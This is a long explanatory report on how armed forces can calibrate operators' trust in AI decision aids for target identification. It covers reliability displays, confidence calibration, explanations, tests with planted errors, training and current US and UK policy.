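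Telling people an aid's overall reliability improved how they used it in the Canadian rifle-device experiments, but a figure given in a briefing doesn't account for later changes in dust, terrain or equipment. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) therefore tested displays that showed reliability alongside the identification. The displays showed reliability as a pie chart or as a mesh that degraded as reliability fell, either combined with the identity symbol or separate from it. In one experiment participants used the displays to engage targets in simulated combat, and in a second they briefly viewed still scenes.

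People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined identity and reliability. Combining them probably helps because a soldier with only a second or two will look at the identity and may never check a separate reliability gauge, but can't read a combined symbol without seeing both. People also told friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in the second experiment they did so only at lower reliability levels.

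This is some of the most relevant evidence because the task was combat identification and the researchers varied the display itself. Its weakness is that they also set the reliability, so the display always showed it correctly. A fielded device has to estimate its own reliability. If it does so from signal strength, it may detect dust but not that a nearby allied unit carries no transponders. The mesh would then look solid when it shouldn't, giving the soldier more reason to trust a misleading "unknown" than if there were no mesh.

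Displays also need to give reliability separately for each output. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a journal article on Knocton's mine-detection work, reports that people who knew the aid's false alarm rate trusted it about equally whether that rate was low or high. The aid's overall reliability was the same in both conditions, so equal overall trust wasn't unreasonable. But an operator should treat an alarm very differently in the two cases. A display can encourage this by showing one reliability figure beside "mine" and another beside "no mine".

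### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

The best test of showing operators an aid's updated confidence comes from civil aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half had a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

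Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls (losses of lift in flight) and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The experiment deserves more weight than most studies that rely on students and questionnaires, because it tested experienced professionals and measured a consequential outcome, stalls.

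Part of the benefit may not carry over to combat, because a pilot who feels an aircraft respond badly can try something else, while a crew that has launched a missile usually has no second attempt. The display could still help the crew decide whether to fire, but the experiment doesn't separate better first decisions from better recoveries. Watching a changing gauge also takes attention, which is a bigger problem for an operator with dozens of tracks than for a pilot with one aircraft.

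### When a score of 80% is really 80%

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. The next table uses invented numbers for a detector that scores how likely each of 1,000 objects is to be hostile. Each cell shows how many of the objects with that score were hostile.

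| Score on the screen | In testing: half of all objects hostile | In use: one in ten hostile | In use: half hostile, heavy dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 of 400 (80%) | 64 of 208 (31%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 20% | 80 of 400 (20%) | 16 of 592 (3%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The detector is perfectly calibrated in testing. In the middle case, it responds to hostile and harmless objects exactly as before, but hostile ones are now rare, so most of the objects it marks as 80% hostile are harmless. Software can correct for this if someone knows the new base rate:

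corrected odds = displayed odds × (current odds of hostile / odds of hostile in testing).

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/9 gives 4 to 9, or 31%, which matches the table. The correction depends on a good estimate of the base rate. If intelligence officers say that one object in ten is hostile when the true figure is three in ten, the corrected display will show 31% for objects that have a 63% chance of being hostile.

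Dust causes a different problem because it changes how objects appear in the detector's images. Adjusting for the base rate can't fix that, so the designers need test data collected in dust. A new type of camouflage or a different camera could make the score unreliable in the same way. A score like "80%" looks so precise that operators may not think to check whether it still applies. The display should therefore show whether current conditions resemble those in which the score was tested, and remove the score if they don't.

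A calibrated score can also be useless. If half of all objects are hostile, a detector that marks every object "50%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish hostile objects from others. A score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose cases marked 80% are correct 95% of the time for tanks and 65% of the time for trucks, and the two are equally common. The score is then calibrated overall, but it gives truck crews much less protection than it appears to.

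Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which showing the AI's confidence in each case improved people's trust calibration but not their performance. This would make sense if people had little evidence of their own, and so no good reason to overrule the AI even at 60% confidence. The score is most useful for deciding which cases to check again when time is short, because a second look is much more likely to change the answer at 60% than at 95%.

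### Explanations that help people check

The most encouraging military result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles through simulated missions, and software recommended a top plan and an alternative for each mission. The researchers had the software show only the plans at the lowest level of transparency, add its reasoning at the next, and add projections and uncertainty at the highest. Participants performed better and trusted the software more as it showed more information, and their workload and response times did not increase.

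The top plan was wrong in three of every eight missions, so someone who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the time. It was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants had that information and could see from the software's reasoning that it had been left out. These conditions are ideal for explanations, because the person has information the software lacks and the alternative plan is ready to use. At Minab, an explanation of the software's reasoning could not have supplied a note that was reportedly in another system.

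More reliable aids may be harder to check in this way. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used a similar planning task with an aid that was reliable in 65% or 90% of trials. More transparency removed the extra under-reliance seen with the less reliable aid, but it did not reduce the over-reliance seen with the more reliable one. Over 120 trials, users of the more reliable aid would have met about 12 unreliable trials, compared with 42 for users of the less reliable aid. People who rarely find an error may stop reading the explanation. This is a serious limit on transparency, because armed forces will presumably try to field the more reliable kind of aid.

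Results from other experiments differ on when transparency helps. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a target-recognition study in which high transparency gave the best performance with a reliable assistant and the worst with an unreliable one, apparently because people had become complacent. It also describes a driving study in which extra spoken information overloaded the driver and cancelled the benefit of a highly reliable collision-avoidance system.

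This disagreement may arise largely because some explanations make errors easier to find than others do. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues studied people solving mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made verifying the answer much easier than solving the maze. The explanations in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues gave people little they could verify, which may be why the main effect was to make people more inclined to agree. Israeli personnel gave AI proposals higher approval when they could see more about the basis for them, which could reflect either better checking or a greater inclination to agree.

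An explanation such as "three sources list this site as military" can persuade a reviewer to accept a target nomination without helping them check it, particularly if all three sources copied the same database. "The newest image used is seven years old, and a newer one is available here" gives the reviewer something to check. This second message might lower trust in a sound nomination for a minute or so, until the reviewer opens the image. The delay matters little for a fixed site, but it could matter a lot for a missile launcher about to move.

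Long explanations do not suit the fastest decisions, since a gunner may have time to read only one symbol. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, argue that common approaches to trust often rely on explanations produced offline, which are poorly suited to time-critical work in the field. Detailed explanations are more useful to people who plan a strike hours ahead or decide beforehand which outputs the gunner may act on.

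### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Software can hide its answer until the operator has given their own. This prevents the answer from shaping what the operator looks for, and it makes any disagreement visible. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, which made people wait for advice or request it. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a procurement team that relies on user satisfaction might pick the wrong design.

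As in the civilian nutrition task, cadets in the West Point aircraft experiment made their own identification before receiving advice. That order may be one reason they so seldom followed wrong advice. If so, operators would follow wrong advice more often with a system such as Maven, which puts a box around a target before anyone has looked at the picture.

Committing to an answer can also make people defend it, which would increase under-reliance. None of these experiments shows how often that would happen with real targets.

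The share of available time that an initial judgement takes depends on the task. If each judgement takes 15 seconds, 1,000 proposals a day would require a little over four hours, or about 2% of the 200 hours available to the 20 reviewers imagined earlier. With 5,000 proposals, the share would be about 10%. A ship's crew with 30 seconds to respond to a missile would spend half their time on the initial judgement. Requiring one could therefore be reckless in air defence, even though it is easy to justify for planned strikes.

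A reviewer could also answer a narrower question than "would you attack this?" For example, they could look at the latest image and write down what the building appears to be before seeing how the database lists it. This takes seconds and tests the part of the nomination that a person can check well.

### Independent checks and rejected options

A second reviewer adds little unless they judge proposals independently of the first. Suppose each reviewer alone catches 80% of wrong proposals. Two working independently will catch 96%. If the second can see that the first approved the target, and therefore catches only 20% of the wrong proposals the first missed, the pair will catch 84%. Either way, pairing takes about twice the staff time, so 20 reviewers who could check 1,000 proposals working alone could check only about 500 in pairs.

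The interface can keep a second reviewer's judgment independent by hiding the first reviewer's decision and, where possible, providing a different source. Two people who study the same outdated photograph will both miss a playground built after it was taken. On the Vincennes, a system that required the captain's adviser to enter the aircraft's altitude from his own console would have forced the check he skipped, but it would also have given him another task in the busiest minutes of the fight. For decisions made under such time pressure, it may be better for the software to compare the spoken or typed report with the radar data and flag any contradiction.

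A planning display can also show which options the software excluded and why. For the helicopter in the clearing, it might list "14 aircraft excluded: more than 15 minutes away" and "friendly unit excluded: no position report for 20 minutes". An officer who knows the helicopter will stay for an hour can lift the time limit, and one who knows where the missing unit is can add it back. This is more useful than a longer list of plans. In the experiment by Rovira and colleagues, a longer list didn't remove the harm from wrong recommendations.

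There is little direct evidence on whether it helps to show operators the options an aid has rejected, and reading them takes time. The display would have to group hundreds of these options by the reason for rejection, and the grouping could hide something important. It also can't list options the designers never included, though always offering "wait and keep watching" would fix one common omission.

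### Prompts that appear when reliance looks wrong

Checking every case takes a lot of effort, so some researchers want software to intervene only when a person seems to be relying on it badly. This might be needed because appropriate reliance depends on people recalibrating their trust when an aid's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*). Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose a method for detecting and correcting poor calibration. In a related online experiment in 2020, 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes and could rely on its automatic inspection or inspect the road themselves. The automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather. Showing people simple cues when they trusted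 it too much significantly improved their calibration.

Prompts suit that task because the software had data on how reliable the inspection was and could detect which method the person chose. A target reviewer's over-reliance is harder to detect. Software could detect that someone approved a strike without opening the images, but not that they opened the images without paying attention to them.

Prompts also cause false alarms. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 950 sound proposals and 10 wrong ones. A prompt that appears for 80% of the wrong approvals and 10% of the sound ones would interrupt them 103 times a day, but only 8 of those interruptions would involve a real error. Reviewers would soon learn to click through the prompts. If each prompt takes two minutes to answer properly, the whole team would spend a total of about three and a half hours a day on them, which is manageable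 if people keep answering properly.

A more ambitious approach is to train an indicator on past decisions to show operators whether to trust their own judgment or the aid's. Henrique and Santos trained one on data from three earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions and calculated that following it would have increased rewards by 10% to 38%. They didn't test whether live users would follow it. Training also requires knowing how past decisions turned out, which is often impossible in targeting. For example, a wrongly approved strike that nobody investigates would enter the training data as a success.

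Other designs change how much authority the software has. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated the planning of a strike with an AI that gives confidence levels and reasons for its proposals. In their model, the rate at which the AI gains authority is 0.45 times trust plus 0.35 times shared awareness, minus 0.25 times uncertainty. They intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but the uncertainty term is too weak to ensure this. At their starting values (0.40 for trust and 0.25 for shared awareness), authority would still rise slightly even if uncertainty reached 1. Their simulation involved no human operators, so it can't show how people would react to these changes in authority.

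When software detects over-reliance, fixing the output may be better than explaining it. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimated both how trustworthy it was and how much the user trusted it, then intervened when the gap became too large. They ran 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal problems. The chatbot was designed to respond to over-trust with explanations, but it was corrections that narrowed the gap, in all six cases where the researchers observed them. Six cases without a controlled comparison are very weak evidence, and the gap may have closed because the answers improved rather than because users became more careful. Better answers would still help someone reviewing targets. If the software can tell that an image is out of date, it should fetch a new one or take the target off the list until someone does.

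## How can armed forces test and maintain well-calibrated trust?

The most direct test is to record what operators decide when an aid is right and when it is wrong, with enough wrong outputs to measure how often operators follow them. Asking operators how much they trust the aid is easier but can't show whether the aid deserves that trust. Good test results go out of date when equipment fails, software changes or a unit moves to a new theatre. Public policies call for testing and training but don't set a standard for operator performance.

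### What a questionnaire misses

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that their trust was well calibrated, because following an aid more often is an improvement only when the aid is right.

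In the same experiment, people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. A questionnaire could therefore make the people who check most carefully look distrustful.

Physical signs have a similar problem. Ding and colleagues point out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust, and a crew under missile attack will have a fast pulse whether or not it trusts its display. Questionnaires are still useful for learning why people behave as they do. If a crew keeps rejecting good advice, for example, its answers may show that it wrongly believes the sensor can't see through rain.

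### Two rates from one set of cases

A better test uses the method of *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which records the operator's own judgement before showing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two rates it yields:

- acceptance of correct advice = wrong first judgements changed to match correct advice / all cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice
- rejection of wrong advice = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

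Suppose two operators each label 400 objects "hostile" or "not hostile". Each operator alone is right 80% of the time, and the aid is right 90% of the time.

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Operator A ends up right | Operator B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| Wrong | Correct | 72 | 54 | 43 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
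| **Total** | | **400** | **366** | **344** |

Operator A accepts correct advice in 54 of 72 cases (75%) and rejects wrong advice in 24 of 32 (75%). For operator B, the rates are 60% and 41%. Each operator changes 62 answers, so a test that counted only changes would make them look identical. But A gets slightly more answers right than the aid alone, which would get 360 right, and B gets fewer.

Studies calculate over-reliance in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance. By that measure, A over-relied in 16 of 40 cases (40%), compared with 8 of 32 (25%) in the table, which excludes the eight cases in which A and the aid made the same mistake. Testers should still report those eight cases separately, because the wrong object may be attacked whether or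 not the aid influenced the operator.

Combining the rates at which people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice into one score can also mislead. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the display. But people rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The score rose because people accepted more correct advice, and most of the advice was correct. A military tester who saw only the combined score might wrongly conclude that explanations had made operators better at catching errors.

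### Why routine use reveals little

A good aid makes so few mistakes that ordinary work provides little evidence of how operators respond to them. An aid that is wrong 2% of the time will make about 10 errors in 500 cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, an operator who catches all 10 could still be following as many as 26% of wrong outputs in the long run, because someone with that rate would catch 10 in a row about 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05). If the aid made 1,000 recommendations a day, about 20 would be wrong, and operators with that rate would accept about five of them.

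For an operator who catches all of *n* errors, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Errors, all caught | True rate of following errors could be as high as | Routine cases needed if the aid is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 |
| 29 | 10% | 1,450 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |

The calculation assumes that each error is a separate test. If all ten came from one out-of-date database, an operator who knew that database was out of date could catch all ten and still miss every other kind of error.

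It also assumes that someone eventually discovers every error. In real operations, the errors that operators catch are the most likely to be recorded. If an operator catches seven of ten errors and nobody notices the other three, the log will contain only the seven that were caught.

Combining the records of 50 operators would provide many more of the aid's errors to study, but would show only the average rate at which operators follow them. A unit in which everyone follows 10% of wrong outputs can have the same average as one in which most people follow none and a few follow nearly all of them. The average would hide the second unit's training problem, which is limited to those few people.

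### Planting errors

Testers can collect errors faster by planting them. They might replay recorded radar tracks with a few labels changed, or insert an old photograph into a copy of a target file. They then know the right answer and can give every operator the same cases. They can also include sound recommendations that look suspicious, to see whether operators trust the aid too little.

The main drawback is that frequent errors change the task. If testers make 10% of outputs wrong, they need only 590 cases to get 59 errors. But the best operator in the earlier example of the 80% aid rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. In the test, this operator would raise accuracy from the aid's 90% to 91.5%. With the real aid, the same behaviour would lower accuracy from 98% to 94.3%. Frequent errors may also keep people alert, so the test could overstate how many errors they would catch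 on a quiet night.

Planting errors at the real rate avoids this problem but may take too long. At ten seconds per case, an operator identifying aircraft could finish 2,950 cases in about eight hours, spread over several sessions. A strike reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each case would need 590 hours for the same number. Twenty reviewers could share the work in about 30 hours each, but the test would then give only the group's average rate.

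Tests with planted errors cover only the errors that testers think to plant. A tester will readily swap the labels of a tank and a truck, but may not think to leave a building on a list of military sites after it has been converted to civilian use. Past accidents and near misses are a good source of less obvious errors to plant.

Secretly testing operators during live operations would give the most realistic results but would usually be reckless. A crew could fire before the tester stepped in, or a false label could spread to other ships over a data link. Operators who knew about the practice might also dismiss a real warning as another test. Simulators and copies of completed cases are much safer, as long as neither can send orders to a weapon.

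### Two studies with military operators

Even a large difference in reliability may not show up in trust ratings. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had 22 US Army drone operators each fly a one-hour simulated mission. Software alerted them to possible enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny that each vehicle was there. The alerts were right 90% of the time for half the operators and 70% for the rest. Ratings on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had expected a large effect, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' average ratings, but the gap was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

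Pandemic restrictions also kept the researchers from recruiting all 34 operators they wanted. With 11 people in each group, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. The task may also have weakened the effect, because operators had to check every alert on video anyway. A false alarm took a little time but gave them little reason to feel exposed to the software's errors.

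Operators with the better software agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. This is weak evidence, because a few answers on long questionnaires often differ by chance. Wilson and colleagues also found that the most tired operators showed the largest difference in trust between the two versions. But that analysis divided 22 people into six groups, and everyone had come to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The researchers also recorded how operators used the alerts but published only the questionnaire results, so the study doesn't show whether either group relied on the software appropriately.

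Scielzo and Lin put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission had five objects that could be real targets or decoys. Software gave each object a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score against data from individual sensors, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet during the mission.

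Average trust was 3.8 in missions where the software was right at the start and 2.4 where it was wrong at the start, whether or not its accuracy later changed. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy sets the level of trust and that later changes within a mission have little effect. If so, a crew may keep trusting equipment that fails halfway through a watch.

The study can't establish this, because the mission that began well had more right recommendations overall. According to the paper's text, it had three right recommendations followed by two wrong ones, while the mission that began badly had three wrong followed by two right. A better test would compare missions with the same number of errors in a different order. The paper's design table also gives a different sequence of errors from the text for two of the four missions. The company that employs both researchers paid for the work,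 which is another reason to want a replication.

Trust ratings during flight did not correlate significantly with how accurately participants identified objects or how often they followed recommendations. Ratings from a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with both, at 0.41 and 0.48. By then, however, participants had received reports on whether their decisions were right, which may arrive late or never in combat. Some participants may therefore have been rating their own results.

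### Letting operators see the aid fail

Experience with an aid can build trust without teaching people where it fails. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 Air Force test pilots about software that takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can switch the software off, so their trust affects whether it saves lives. Seeing the system in action appeared to be an important reason for trusting it, but the most important was that it rarely intervened without need. To achieve this, its designers had pilots fly towards the ground, pull up when they felt they had to, and rate their anxiety. They then set the software to act later than the pilots would.

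These pilots had mostly seen the system succeed. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively. Demonstrations alone could encourage that belief, so training also needs to include situations the system can't handle.

An instructor training a crew that identifies aircraft could disable the IFF interrogator, leave old replies on the screen, or have the software label a friendly jet as a missile. Trainees would learn what each fault looks like and which other evidence they can still use. They also need sessions in which everything works, or they may learn to reject good advice. There is little direct evidence on how long such training helps combat identification crews, so instructors should test trainees again months later with faults they haven't practised.

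Training doesn't guarantee that people will use an aid. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied US Army crews who operated armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises in 2020. The crews often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, but they reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand despite substantial training. Because the vehicles were early prototypes, working by hand may have been the right choice. The researchers would need to know whether the automated functions would have done better before calling it under-reliance.

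### Faults, handovers and updates

Operators also need to know what is currently wrong with their equipment. The incoming watch on the Gettysburg did not know about the ship's IFF fault, and they would not have learned of it from better training in how IFF normally works. In a useful handover, the outgoing watch names the fault, describes how it appears on the screen, and explains what the crew should do differently.

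Warnings about faults are more useful with numbers, if someone can estimate them. Operators who hear only that "IFF is unreliable" each have to guess how much a missing reply still means. It is much more useful to tell them that "three in ten friendly aircraft are showing as unknown". In the earlier example, where 90% of aircraft were friendly, this fault meant that a silent track was probably a friend, when it would otherwise probably have been an enemy.

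The incoming watch should repeat the important faults back so the outgoing watch can catch any misunderstanding. The list has to be short, because a crew that hears about 40 minor faults may forget an important one. Intermittent faults can return after the handover, so someone still has to check during the watch that the system identifies known friendly aircraft as friendly.

A software update can make an aid more accurate and still lead operators to miss more of its errors. Suppose an aid makes 10 errors in every 100 cases, all of them in dust, and operators have learned to check its output in dust. They catch eight errors and miss two. An update cuts the errors to five, but all of them now occur in clear air. If operators keep checking only in dust, they will miss all five.

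After an update, the services need to retest operators and software together, because a test of the software alone would show only the improvement. They also need to tell operators where the errors now occur. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organizations consider requalifying users after important changes. They contrast this with Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars, in which drivers received new software and a written summary but no training. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust in it over to other systems. An operator who moves from a good sensor to a poor one may do the same.

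A new theatre can have a similar effect without any change to the software, because a different share of friendly aircraft changes how likely an "unknown" aircraft is to be friendly. Dust, unfamiliar vehicles or an ally's transponders can also change how often the aid is wrong. Retesting everything before each deployment would be expensive, but a unit could start with a small set of recorded local cases and run a full test if the results differ from those of the original test.

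Pressure to field weapons quickly works against thorough testing. In November 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a Pentagon memorandum meant to speed up the approval of weapons that can bring down drones. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum tells the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This is reasonable for hazards such as a faulty fuse, which stay much the same from one base to another. But if a weapon moves from a base where most drones are hostile to one where most belong to hobbyists, its operators face a very different identification problem. The policy will be much safer if officials count such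 a move as a material change.

### How the Army and Navy ran similar machines

In their 2024 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Crews of both systems can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. Both systems can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless a person stops them. Each service therefore had a great deal of choice about what people would do.

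The Army's default to automatic mode and its rote drills encouraged Patriot crews to rely on the machine. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors on an Aegis ship helped identify a track, and they could still do the work by hand when the system was in an automatic mode. The Navy also put responsibility firmly on the people on watch. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organization's staffing, training and orders can bias operators towards the machine or towards human judgement.

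The comparison is useful but can't show which approach is safer. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, while a ship usually faces a wider mix of aircraft and has more people to handle them. There have also been too few mistaken attacks in either service to compare their error rates. The Gettysburg shot down an American jet the month after the brief appeared, so the Navy's emphasis on human judgement did not prevent its sailors from trusting faulty equipment.

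A service should test the whole crew with the staffing, orders and software mode it will use in combat. Good results with Patriot in semi-automatic mode would be weak evidence of how a crew would perform in automatic mode, where the system launches the missile unless the crew intervenes. Adding people won't necessarily help catch errors if they all depend on the same IFF display.

### What current rules require

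The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, further checks after changes, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. None of these requirements limits how many wrong outputs operators may accept.

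That version may no longer be current. In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline fell in early September.

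The scope of the rules is also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. This matters for decision support because the directive covers weapon systems. Developers of software that only recommends targets could argue that it isn't part of a weapon, even though it could influence thousands of attacks.

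The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the new text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that under the doctrine, the military should avoid relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But when a person monitors the software instead of starting each attack, an attack can go ahead if that person is distracted. A test would have to measure how often monitors stop wrong actions in time and how often they stop correct ones.

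International and British policies are similarly general. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy says that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how the ministry should apply the policy's principles. Drafts before the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons have also included measures to reduce automation bias, but these drafts are not binding.

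These public texts do not specify how many errors a test must contain, which rates to measure, or whether a change in the share of friendly aircraft requires a new test. Classified test plans may be more precise. A single limit for every system would be a mistake, since mislabeling a decoy does much less harm than mislabeling an airliner. But a service could meet a general duty to train people about automation bias with a one-hour slide presentation, without finding out whether its operators catch 30% or 90% of an aid's errors.
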